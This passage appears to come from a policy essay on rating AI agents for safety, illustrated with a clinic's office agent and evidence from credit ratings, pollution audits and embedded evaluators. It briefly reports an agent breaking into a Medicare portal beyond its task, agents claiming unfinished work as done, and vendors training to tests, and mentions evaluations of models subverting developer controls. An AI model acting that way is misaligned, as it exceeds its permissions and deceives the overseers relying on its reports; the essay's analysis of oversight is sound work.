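The rates are upper limits at 95 percent confidence, and the two for tests with no failures come from the 3/n rule. Sixty fake invoices are very little evidence, but the bank's limit keeps the possible loss so small that payments still score 90. The agent handled more than three times as many emergency emails without a failure, yet it scores only 20 on them because each failure does a thousand times as much harm.

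Thin evidence lowers the score even if the agent never fails. With no failures, the agent would score 0 after 20 emergency emails, 45 after 2,000 and 70 after 20,000. A score of 20 can therefore mean that an agent is dangerous or that nobody has tested it enough, so the rater should publish the number of tests beside the score. Naik and colleagues instead limit an agent to two stripes unless it shows its safety behaviours in actual runs.

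### Step 4: Score foreseeability

One of the two records the rater uses is the vendor's forecasts of which test tasks the agent would fail. If the forecasts' skill, measured against always predicting the average failure rate, is 40 percent, they earn 40 points.

The second record is the list of hazards that the vendor published before selling the previous version. As in the earlier example, the list covered three of the nine serious incidents that a generic list would have missed, which gives 33 points.

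The foreseeability score is 33, the lower of the two. An average would let good forecasts make up for a poor list, even though the forecasts cover only situations the testers thought of.

The figure of 33 is based on only nine incidents, so the vendor's true share could be as low as about 10 percent. If the rater used that lower limit, as it does for safety, a vendor with few incidents could rarely score well. It seems fairer to use 33 and publish the range.

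Missed emergencies are harder to score. The agent missed none of the 200 test emails, so the rater has no failures to predict and can't calculate forecast skill. The rater could try more difficult emails, or use the method that Jones and colleagues developed for forecasting rare behaviour. Until it has a result, it should treat the foreseeability of missed emergencies as low.

### Step 5: Combine the scores

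The agent's safety scores for bookings, payments and emergencies are 90, 90 and 20. Its overall safety score depends heavily on how the rater combines them.

| Method | Overall safety score |
|---|---|
| Average | 67 |
| Weighted average (bookings 1, payments 2, emergencies 3) | 55 |
| Geometric mean (the cube root of 90 × 90 × 20) | 54.5 |
| Average, but no more than 30 if a critical score is below 30 | 30 |
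| Weighted average, but no more than the lowest critical score | 20 |
| Lowest score | 20 |
| Add up the possible harm in dollars, then score the total | 20 |

A clinic might well buy an agent that scored 67, but that average is misleading. The vendor could raise it by the same amount by improving bookings from 90 to 100 or emergencies from 20 to 30. Improving bookings would remove about $160 a year of possible harm, while improving emergencies would remove more than $90,000.

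Some published methods for scoring agents limit this problem. *AgentAudit* (2026) takes a weighted sum of ten scores, but caps the total at 30 if the score for security, tool faithfulness or execution integrity is 29.9 or lower. A small change near that threshold can therefore change the total a lot. If all ten scores had equal weight and the other nine were 95, lowering the security score from 31 to 29 would reduce the total from 89 to 30.

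The AgentPex tool in *Willful Disobedience* (2026) avoids that jump by capping the total at the lowest critical score. It also treats a task's final result as critical if the agent does something it should have refused, such as completing a forbidden booking.

Using the lowest score has drawbacks too. The vendor gets no credit for improving any other score, and measurement error tends to lower the grade more as the list of hazards grows. If an agent deserves 70 on each of ten hazards, and each measurement has a standard error of 10 points, the lowest score will average about 55. Adding up the harm in dollars is better because every improvement counts in proportion to the harm it prevents.

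Even then, the regulator has to decide whether an agent's benefits can make up for its harms. They can if both go to the same person. A clinic that loses $200 to a fake invoice may have saved far more on bookings, and it chose to buy the agent. A patient with chest pain didn't choose the agent and gains little from the clinic's cheaper bookkeeping. The agent should therefore have to meet one minimum score for avoiding death and serious injury, and another for avoiding harm to outsiders, such as a company whose computers it breaks into. Good scores elsewhere shouldn't make up for failing either one.

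The rater could also merge safety and foreseeability into one grade. The University of York's *Practical guidance* on comparing robots and other autonomous systems says a safety indicator for consumers must be simple yet informative. A single grade is simpler. A clinic could compare ten agents in a minute, and a law could set one minimum grade.

But a score of 33 would be alarming for safety and fairly good for foreseeability. In the earlier forecasting example, a skill of 28 percent was enough for the receptionist to know which emails to check. The clinic should also respond to low safety by keeping the agent away from the dangerous task, but when foreseeability is low it doesn't know which task that is, so it should limit the harm any single mistake can do. Two grades are therefore more useful than one, and a law that needs one label could use the worse of them.

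### Step 6: Set an expiry date and the changes that require a new rating

*Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) proposes a strict certificate for agents. It expires after a set time, belongs to a single agent, and names the exact code, the model version and the version of the ontology, a formal description of the business. A change to any of these cancels it. The paper's pilot study didn't test these rules, and they would be hard on the clinic's vendor, which would lose its certificate by correcting a spelling mistake in the code. A rater could match the response to the change:

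| Change | What the rater does |
|---|---|
| The developer replaces or alters the model | Suspends the rating until the vendor has rerun all the tests |
| The vendor adds a tool | Marks the new tool as untested |
| The clinic raises the payment limit | Recalculates the score for payments |
| The vendor rewrites the instructions | Keeps the rating if an automatic rerun gives similar results |
| A serious incident occurs that isn't on the hazard list | Reviews the foreseeability score |
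| The vendor changes the colours on the screen | Nothing |

The rating could last six months if nothing changes. At the pace METR measured in November, the length of software tasks that models can complete would roughly triple in that time, so fraudsters would have much better tools.

An agent can also change by learning. *Liability regimes in the age of AI* (2022) calls it reasonable to assume that safety rules wouldn't let a system keep learning if this could affect its behaviour after certification. The clinic's agent might not fit that assumption, because keeping notes on how the receptionist likes things done could change how it behaves. After a year, those notes might include "always pay the cleaners quickly". The rater could test the agent with a year's worth of notes already loaded.

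A rating's expiry matters only if somebody acts on it. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) proposes a national register of frontier models that would require disclosure but no particular tests. Commercial buyers would have to verify a model's registration, possibly each time they called the model, or face penalties. The government could then quickly stop a model's use by suspending its registration. A rating could work similarly. The clinic's bank would check the agent's rating before each payment and refuse to pay if the rating had lapsed.

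### Using the rating to decide on approval

Suppose the regulator counts a safety score of 70 or more as high, and a foreseeability score of 25 or more. It could then start from this table:

| | High foreseeability | Low foreseeability |
|---|---|---|
| **High safety** | Allow general sale | Allow sale with limits on losses and on the number of customers |
| **Low safety** | Allow trials in which people check the risky tasks | Refuse |

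The agent's possible harm from bookings and payments together is $500 a year, which gives a safety score of about 83. Given that score and a foreseeability score of 33, the regulator could allow general sale. The emergency feature has a safety score of 20 and unknown foreseeability, so the regulator would refuse it.

The vendor could still collect evidence by letting the agent draft replies that patients never see. To reach a safety score of 70, the agent would need to process about 20,000 emergency emails without missing one. Together, 1,000 clinics would receive that many in 20 weeks.

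A supervised trial makes sense if people know where the danger is. For example, if an agent misses emergencies only when patients write in Spanish, a nurse could read every Spanish email while the vendor works on the problem. An agent that fails rarely but in ways no one expects needs limits that work whatever goes wrong, such as the bank's limit on payments.

The table can't replace judgment about severity. An agent that predictably leaked every patient's file would fall under "allow trials", but no regulator should allow its use with real patients. Regulators should therefore apply the separate minimums from step 5 before using the table.

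### Scales based on autonomy

Other proposals sort agents by how much they do without a person. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a scale with four degrees from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The clinic's agent could fall under a different degree for each task.

| Degree of autonomy | Who decides | Example at the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| None | The agent recommends and a person decides whether to act | The agent suggests which supplier to use |
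| Low | The agent acts only if a person approves | A payment above the limit |
| Medium | The agent acts unless a person stops it | An order that goes out at noon unless the receptionist cancels it |
| High | The agent acts without a person | A booking |

Interface proposes five levels, based on what an agent can do, who controls it and which tools it can reach. At levels 1 and 2, liability for harm stays largely with the user. It starts to shift to developers at levels 3 and 4, and developers bear more of it at level 5 because the user has little control.

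These scales don't measure how often an agent goes wrong, so a careful agent and a reckless one with the same permissions would get the same level. *Recursive Governance* (2026), which scores risk for companies that use agents, combines a five-step autonomy scale with the complexity of the agent's tools and the worst harm it could do, from 1 to 10. It doesn't include a measured failure rate either.

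Autonomy is more useful for deciding how much evidence to require. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that succeeds on 90 percent of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable if it works alone. The regulator could therefore require higher scores for bookings, which nobody checks, than for payments that a receptionist confirms.

The Future of Life Institute proposes tying approval to a scale that sorts AI systems by autonomy, generality and intelligence. A system that is strong in one of these would need safety audits before deployment. For a system strong in two, the developer would have to register before training, and national authorities would then have to approve an assessment showing that the risk of major harm was below a set level. A general office agent might fall into either group, depending on what counts as strong.

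Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, want to measure agency inside the model and limit it there. They divide it into three parts: how rigidly the model keeps its preferences, how far it works without asking for help, and how persistently it pursues a goal when it meets obstacles. Their method has four steps:

1. Researchers run the model through scenarios that involve one of these traits.
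2. They train a simple program, called a probe, to read the strength of the trait from the model's internal activity, and another to find the direction in which that activity shifts as the trait gets stronger.
3. An operator chooses a target between −1 and 1 on a slider.
4. While the model works, a controller pushes its activity in that direction, or the opposite one, until the reading matches the target.

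Earlier researchers used a similar method to adjust a chatbot's estimates of its user's age, gender, education and income. Boddy and Joseph haven't yet tested their method on agency. If it works, regulators could set agency limits for each industry and an absolute ceiling for all agents, and insurers could charge more for agents with higher readings.

The agent that broke into the Medicare portal had already failed to get data from another agency, and a lower persistence setting might have made it stop there. But persistence also helps the clinic's agent try another time slot when the first is full. Limiting agency also wouldn't prevent simple errors, since a model with very little persistence can still tell a patient with a heart attack to wait. And unlike the bank's payment limit, the sliders require access to the model's internal activity, which only the developer has, so the clinic's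 vendor couldn't install them on a model it used over the internet.

### False precision

The score of 20 for emergencies is a rough estimate, based on the assumption that one missed emergency in 50 leads to a death. If the true figure is one in ten, the score falls to 3, and if it is one in 500, the score rises to 45. The regulator would refuse the feature in all three cases, so a rough score can still support a firm decision. A rough score is much less helpful for an agent that scores 68 or 72.

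*KYA* (2026) scores an agent's risk from 0 to 100 and by default requires explicit approval for scores of 85 or more, so a single point can determine whether an agent needs approval. In its medical example, an agent that suggests diagnoses scores 84 but is still labelled critical, possibly because users can lower the threshold.

One remedy is to publish scores in broad bands. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) uses steps of 25 points in the middle of its scale and 10 at the ends, because distinguishing nothing from almost nothing takes more precision. Bands still have cut-offs, but a regulator could avoid relying on a single one by letting the vendor sell to more clinics as its score rises.

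Another remedy is to publish the uncertainty. *Confidence regions for SAFE AI compliance scores* (2026) calculates confidence intervals for combined scores and recommends reporting how the components are correlated. For the clinic's agent, the correlation would show whether the model's mistakes with invoices and with emergencies tend to occur together. But such an interval covers only measurement error, so it would leave out the uncertainty in the number of deaths per missed emergency, which was an assumption.

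### Training to the test

A vendor that knows the 200 emergency emails can train its agent to recognise them, and the clean result would then not show how the agent handles other emails. The rater should keep its tests secret and write new ones for each rating.

It should also check how the agent passed. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) examined five agent configurations on 108 tasks. All five passed some tasks without traceable computation behind the answer, and all sometimes reported finishing work they hadn't finished. When the team ran each task five times, between 18 and 46 percent of tasks moved between score bands. The team leaves the original benchmark score unchanged and reports beside it whether a reader should believe that score. A rater could do the same for the clinic's agent, and count a pass only if the logs show how the agent earned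 it.

A vendor can raise its foreseeability score by making its product fail more often in predictable ways. Suppose the vendor in the forecasting example makes the agent fail every time on 100 of the easy emails, such as those with attachments. Anyone can predict these failures perfectly, so the skill rises from 28 to about 61 percent, although the agent fails almost twice as often. The rater can expose this by publishing the failure rate next to the skill.

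### Use outside the rated setting

The score of 90 for payments depends on the $200 limit. If a clinic raises the limit to $4,000, the possible harm rises to $4,800 a year and the score falls to 58, below the regulator's cut-off, even though the agent hasn't changed. A cardiology clinic that gets ten emergency emails a week instead of one would have ten times the possible harm from missed emergencies.

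The vendor could build the rating into the product. When the receptionist raises the limit, the settings page would show the new score and a confirmation prompt. This works for settings the software can read, but is harder for uses nobody planned, such as ranking job applicants. Rane proposes a legal presumption against using AI for decisions that could seriously harm people. A required review before anyone puts a vetted model to a new use could help a developer overcome that presumption. The clinic's vendor could apply this by blocking unrated tasks until somebody has reviewed them, but the agent would then be much less useful as a general assistant.

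## Who does the rating, who pays, and whether ratings change behaviour

In most private markets, the firm that wants a rating chooses the rater and pays it. Suppose two raters each charge $50,000 a year to rate office agents. If one grades strictly, the vendor of the clinic's agent will hire the other, and the strict rater has to relax its standards or lose business. Grades can rise this way even if no one takes a bribe.

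### Credit ratings before the 2008 crisis

Credit rating agencies grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to default. Investors used to pay for these grades through subscriptions. In 1970 Moody's began charging the companies that issue the bonds instead, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) did the same for corporate bonds in 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares the two agencies' grades for the same bonds before and after S&P's switch. S&P graded lower than Moody's while it still charged investors, but the difference disappeared once it charged issuers. S&P had raised its grades only where the temptation to do so was greatest, for bonds that promised larger fees or came from weaker borrowers.

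By the 2000s the credit rating agencies were earning large fees from securities built from thousands of home loans. A few investment banks assembled most of these securities and could easily take their business to another agency. The US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that Moody's had given nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities its top grade, AAA, between 2000 and 2007. Moody's later downgraded 83 percent of the mortgage securities it had graded AAA in 2006.

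In *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, Griffin and Tang (2012) examined 916 collateralized debt obligations, which pool debts and divide the income into safer and riskier slices. They found that a leading agency often rated a larger slice AAA than its own main model supported. The deals with the biggest upward adjustments later had the most severe downgrades.

The credit rating agencies failed partly because of who paid them, but also because they badly underestimated the chance that house prices would fall across the whole country at once. A rater paid by investors could have made the same mistake. AI raters could also share a blind spot, such as never testing what an agent does when a bank's website is down.

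### The trial in Gujarat

The best evidence on how to fix the conflict of interest comes from audits of factory pollution in Gujarat, India. Many factories there had to have an outside auditor measure their pollution every year and report it to the regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with the regulator on 473 factories. About half kept the old system. For the others, chosen at random, the experiment changed several things together:

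- The auditor was one that the researchers had assigned at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee.
- Other technicians repeated some of the auditor's measurements soon afterwards, without warning.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the repeat measurements.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of factories broke the limit for particles in smoke, but the researchers took their own measurements and found that 59 percent did. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time told the truth much more often under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from hiring more honest people.

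Factories under the new system also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and most of the reduction came from the dirtiest ones. Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment in 2015.

The experiment can't show how much each change contributed, because the researchers introduced them together. It also took place under a regulator that could close a factory, so an honest report had consequences. An honest grade for an AI agent might achieve much less if nobody had to act on it.

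A rough calculation suggests why assigning raters at random matters so much. If a lenient grade keeps a client who pays $50,000 a year for five years, the rater gains $250,000. If a regulator redoes one rating in ten and always recognises a lenient one, the fine would have to exceed $2.5 million to make leniency unprofitable. A fine that large could bankrupt a small rater. With random assignment, leniency wins no future work, so a much smaller fine is enough.

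### Who could rate AI products

| Rater | Example | Who usually pays | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government body | AISI in Britain, CAISI in the United States | Taxpayers, or fees set by law | Politicians can lean on it |
| Accredited private body | The EU's notified bodies | The rated firm | It competes for clients |
| Non-profit | The Future of Life Institute | Donors | It sees mainly what companies disclose |
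| Evaluators inside a company | METR at Anthropic | Donors, with computing from the company | The company can end the arrangement |

A government label can fail even when no client pays for a good grade. In 2010 the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, applied for Energy Star, the US label for energy efficiency, on behalf of 20 fictitious products. It got the label for 15 of them, including an alarm clock that ran on petrol. The programme had mostly accepted manufacturers' claims without checking them, and it soon began requiring tests by outside laboratories.

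Accredited private bodies look like the best choice for products such as the clinic's agent, because hundreds of vendors may need a rating and a government office would struggle to keep up. They also suit the Gujarat method, in which each vendor would pay a fixed fee into a pool and the regulator would pick the rater. The method suits frontier developers less well, because there are only a handful of them and not many more teams able to test their models, so every rater would soon know every developer. For frontier models, it's probably more important that somebody outside the industry pays the rater and that the developer can't dismiss the rater.

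Insurers could also fund ratings. Car insurers, who pay for many crash injuries, fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American crash-test organisation. The IIHS usually buys its test cars from dealers, so a manufacturer can't supply a specially prepared one. A rater of office agents could likewise buy an ordinary subscription under another name.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

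The largest experiment in AI rating so far began in the autumn of 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the aim is to narrow the gap between what the company knows about its systems and what evaluators know. Anthropic wants its evaluators to hold no equity in the company and not to depend on it financially. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six METR employees now have Anthropic equipment, office space and access to internal tools.

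OpenAI followed in November with OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named four organisations.

| Evaluator | What it examines | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Anthropic can't veto a report but can require redactions in set categories |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert their developer's controls | Six people for four months, and two public reports |
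| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, with a public report on released models only |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Mainly advice to OpenAI's researchers, with some findings published |

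Neither METR nor Transluce takes money from the company it examines. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that OpenAI covers only the computing costs and provides devices and a workspace. METR is funded by donations and refuses those from employees of frontier AI companies, but it makes heavy use of free tokens, which are units of model use that it would otherwise have to buy. In August METR announced about $71 million in new commitments over six months, so it could probably operate without the free tokens. But it can't buy access to an unreleased model, so a developer has some influence over an evaluator it doesn't pay.

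Goodfire's position is less clear. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks its role looks much like contract work, since OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience. Mowshowitz also relays a press report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. An evaluator that might sell itself to OpenAI has a reason to stay on good terms with it, but turning down that much money is fairly good evidence of independence.

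### What the evaluators may publish

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5, was the first large report from inside Anthropic. It examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR spent eleven weeks on the work, with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

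METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the material could help other AI developers move faster. That is plausible for a report about research methods, but readers have to take much of the argument on trust. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from this report, not just the narrow categories it announced in October, such as customer data and model architecture. METR began the work in August, before that announcement, so later reports may be fuller.

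METR did have the right to say that Anthropic had redacted evidence and whether this affected its findings. Apollo Research, whose *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls such rights essential, negotiated something similar at OpenAI. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. The limit on publishing what employees say protects OpenAI from gossip, but also makes it harder for an employee to warn the public through an evaluator.

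Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The agent that broke into the Medicare portal was internal, so Transluce would report a similar discovery to the committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board that receives the full report, but couldn't make it public.

### Whether the evaluators are independent

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September, and critics soon pointed out that the November terms offered less. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained in MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors had very narrow scopes, that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and it expects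 to deepen the arrangements. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. Transluce itself says its access isn't comparable to an employee's.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, questions whether METR is independent enough to check Anthropic. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but Gyges points out that Anthropic can revoke METR's authority at any time, which a bank can't do to its examiners.

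METR's record is better than one would expect from this argument. In May, METR (2026) reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its own conclusion. Among other things, METR criticised the size and wording of a staff survey that Anthropic had used as evidence. Friendly reviewers were therefore able to publish an embarrassing verdict, though publishing one that would delay a valuable product will be a harder test.

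Gyges is right about authority, though. In an earlier exercise with several developers, described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the companies approved which non-public information METR could disclose. All of METR's inside access to these companies has depended on their consent.

### The accord's auditors

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the White House accord calls for outside auditors without defining who is qualified, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could hire the same firm that designed its safety controls, give it a narrow task and publish a favourable report. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial ties and independent reviews of the auditors' work. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, so such rules would help it win business.

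The criticism is correct, but the proposed remedies would still let the company choose and pay its auditor. American regulators had formally recognised the main credit rating agencies since 1975, and that didn't stop the agencies from inflating grades.

Even a fully independent auditor needs a standard to audit against. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to escape human control. Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity. A financial auditor can check a company's accounts against detailed accounting rules, but an AI auditor often has to decide what would count as safe. Cotra therefore puts more weight on publishing the evidence so that other researchers can debate it. The clinic's agent is easier to audit because people can agree on what counts as paying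 a fake invoice.

### Restaurant grades

An accurate grade makes products safer only if somebody responds to it. The best-known evidence that people do comes from Los Angeles County, which began putting hygiene grades of A, B or C in restaurant windows in 1998. Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, found that inspection scores rose and that customers started to favour cleaner restaurants. Where display was compulsory, an A raised a restaurant's revenue by about 5.7 percent. They also compared the county's hospital admissions for food-related illness with those in the rest of California from 1995 to 1999, and estimated that the grades cut admissions by 20 percent.

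For years, supporters of public ratings cited that 20 percent fall. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) added more hospital data and records of illnesses that doctors must report, and found no good evidence that the grades had caused it. Southern California had suffered the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history before the grades began, so illness would have fallen afterwards anyway. The original method also showed the same "effect" in other Southern California counties, which hadn't changed their grading.

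The later paper mainly undermines the finding about illness, so the grades may still have done some good. But higher inspection scores are weak evidence of cleaner kitchens, because an inspector can easily overlook a cracked tile to lift a restaurant from 89 points to the 90 needed for an A.

### Crash-test stars

Car ratings are more firmly linked to actual harm. The US government has published crash-test results since the late 1970s and star ratings since 1993. Kahane (1994), in a study for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, looked at real head-on collisions between two cars of similar weight, one with good test results and one with poor results. The driver of the car with good results was 20 to 25 percent less likely to die.

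This shows that the tests measure something real, which no one has yet shown for AI safety grades. It doesn't show that publishing the results made cars safer, because seat-belt laws, compulsory airbags and lawsuits were changing cars over the same period. Eventually almost every new car got four or five stars, so the ratings told buyers very little, and the government made the tests harder for 2011 models.

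Manufacturers also learned what the tests covered. In 2012 the IIHS began crashing the driver's-side front corner of cars into a barrier, and manufacturers strengthened that corner. In 2016 the IIHS took seven small SUVs with a good rating on this test and crashed them on the passenger's side. Only one would have earned a good rating. The manufacturers had made their cars safer, but mostly for the driver. When the IIHS started rating the passenger's side too, manufacturers had a reason to strengthen it as well.

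The vendor of the clinic's agent could do the same thing with less effort. If the rater tests invoices only in English, the vendor can raise its score by improving how the agent handles those, without improving how it handles Spanish invoices from the clinic's suppliers.

### A label that attracted the wrong firms

Some labels mislead buyers. Websites paid for the well-known TRUSTe seal to show that they respected visitors' privacy. Edelman (2011), in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, used independent data on which sites sent spam or spread unwanted software to compare sites with and without the seal. Sites with the seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy.

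The seal was easy to get, and dubious sites had the most to gain from it, since famous shops didn't need one. The same could happen with AI agents if a certificate costs little and requires few tests. Unknown vendors with bad products would buy it first, and clinics would then be safer choosing an agent without a certificate.

### What AI companies have done about their grades

The clearest case of AI companies responding to a public ranking is discouraging. Chatbot Arena ranks models by the votes of users, who compare replies from two unnamed models and pick the better one. Singh and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta had privately tested 27 versions on the site before releasing Llama 4. If 27 versions are equally good and the company publishes only the best result, chance alone will lift that result about two standard errors above the true quality. Meta also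 promoted Llama 4 with the high ranking of a different version from the one it released to the public.

Chatbot Arena ranks models by popularity, not safety, but it shows that developers will work hard for a score that customers and journalists watch. A safety rating they watched as closely would attract the same effort. The rater could limit this by counting every version a vendor submits.

There is much less evidence that a safety grade has changed a company's conduct. Companies do answer the Future of Life Institute's survey, though xAI stopped. OpenAI, for example, answered that outside assessors had tested early and final versions of its o3 model (Future of Life Institute, 2025). But the testing predated the survey, and OpenAI had already described some of it in its own documents, so the survey made the information easier to find without changing what the company did.

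Inspection inside companies seems to have had more effect. Anthropic found its fourth hacking incident while collecting transcripts for METR. METR's November report also led some people in the field to call for new rules on using AI to speed up AI research, according to MPR News. Outside evaluators may therefore influence companies mainly through staff and legislators rather than customers.

No published study seems to have measured whether customers leave an AI product after it gets a bad safety grade. An online shop for business software could find out fairly easily by showing safety grades for office agents to a random half of its visitors and comparing what the two halves buy.

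### Who sees the grade and who gets hurt

Diners in Los Angeles saw a restaurant's grade on the way in, could go to another restaurant, and would have been the ones to fall ill. The clinic's owner is in a similar position with fake invoices, because the clinic bears the loss. If the shop listed a payment score beside each agent's price, the owner would have a strong reason to read it.

Today the owner is unlikely to see any such score, and the vendor may not advertise which model its agent uses. A law could require the vendor to show the score at the point of sale, much as Los Angeles required restaurants to post their hygiene grades in the window.

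Showing the grade to the owner helps a patient with chest pain much less, because the patient probably doesn't know the agent exists. An owner can save money by choosing a cheaper agent that scores 90 on payments and 20 on emergencies, but the patient bears the risk. Car ratings have the same limitation. American star ratings measure how well a car protects the people inside it, and a buyer who wants five stars may choose a heavy vehicle that is more dangerous to a cyclist.

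The clinic could also tell patients about the grade, but few people with chest pain would compare clinics by their software. For harms like these, somebody else has to act on the rating. An insurer could charge the clinic more for a low emergency score, for example, or a regulator could refuse to allow the feature.
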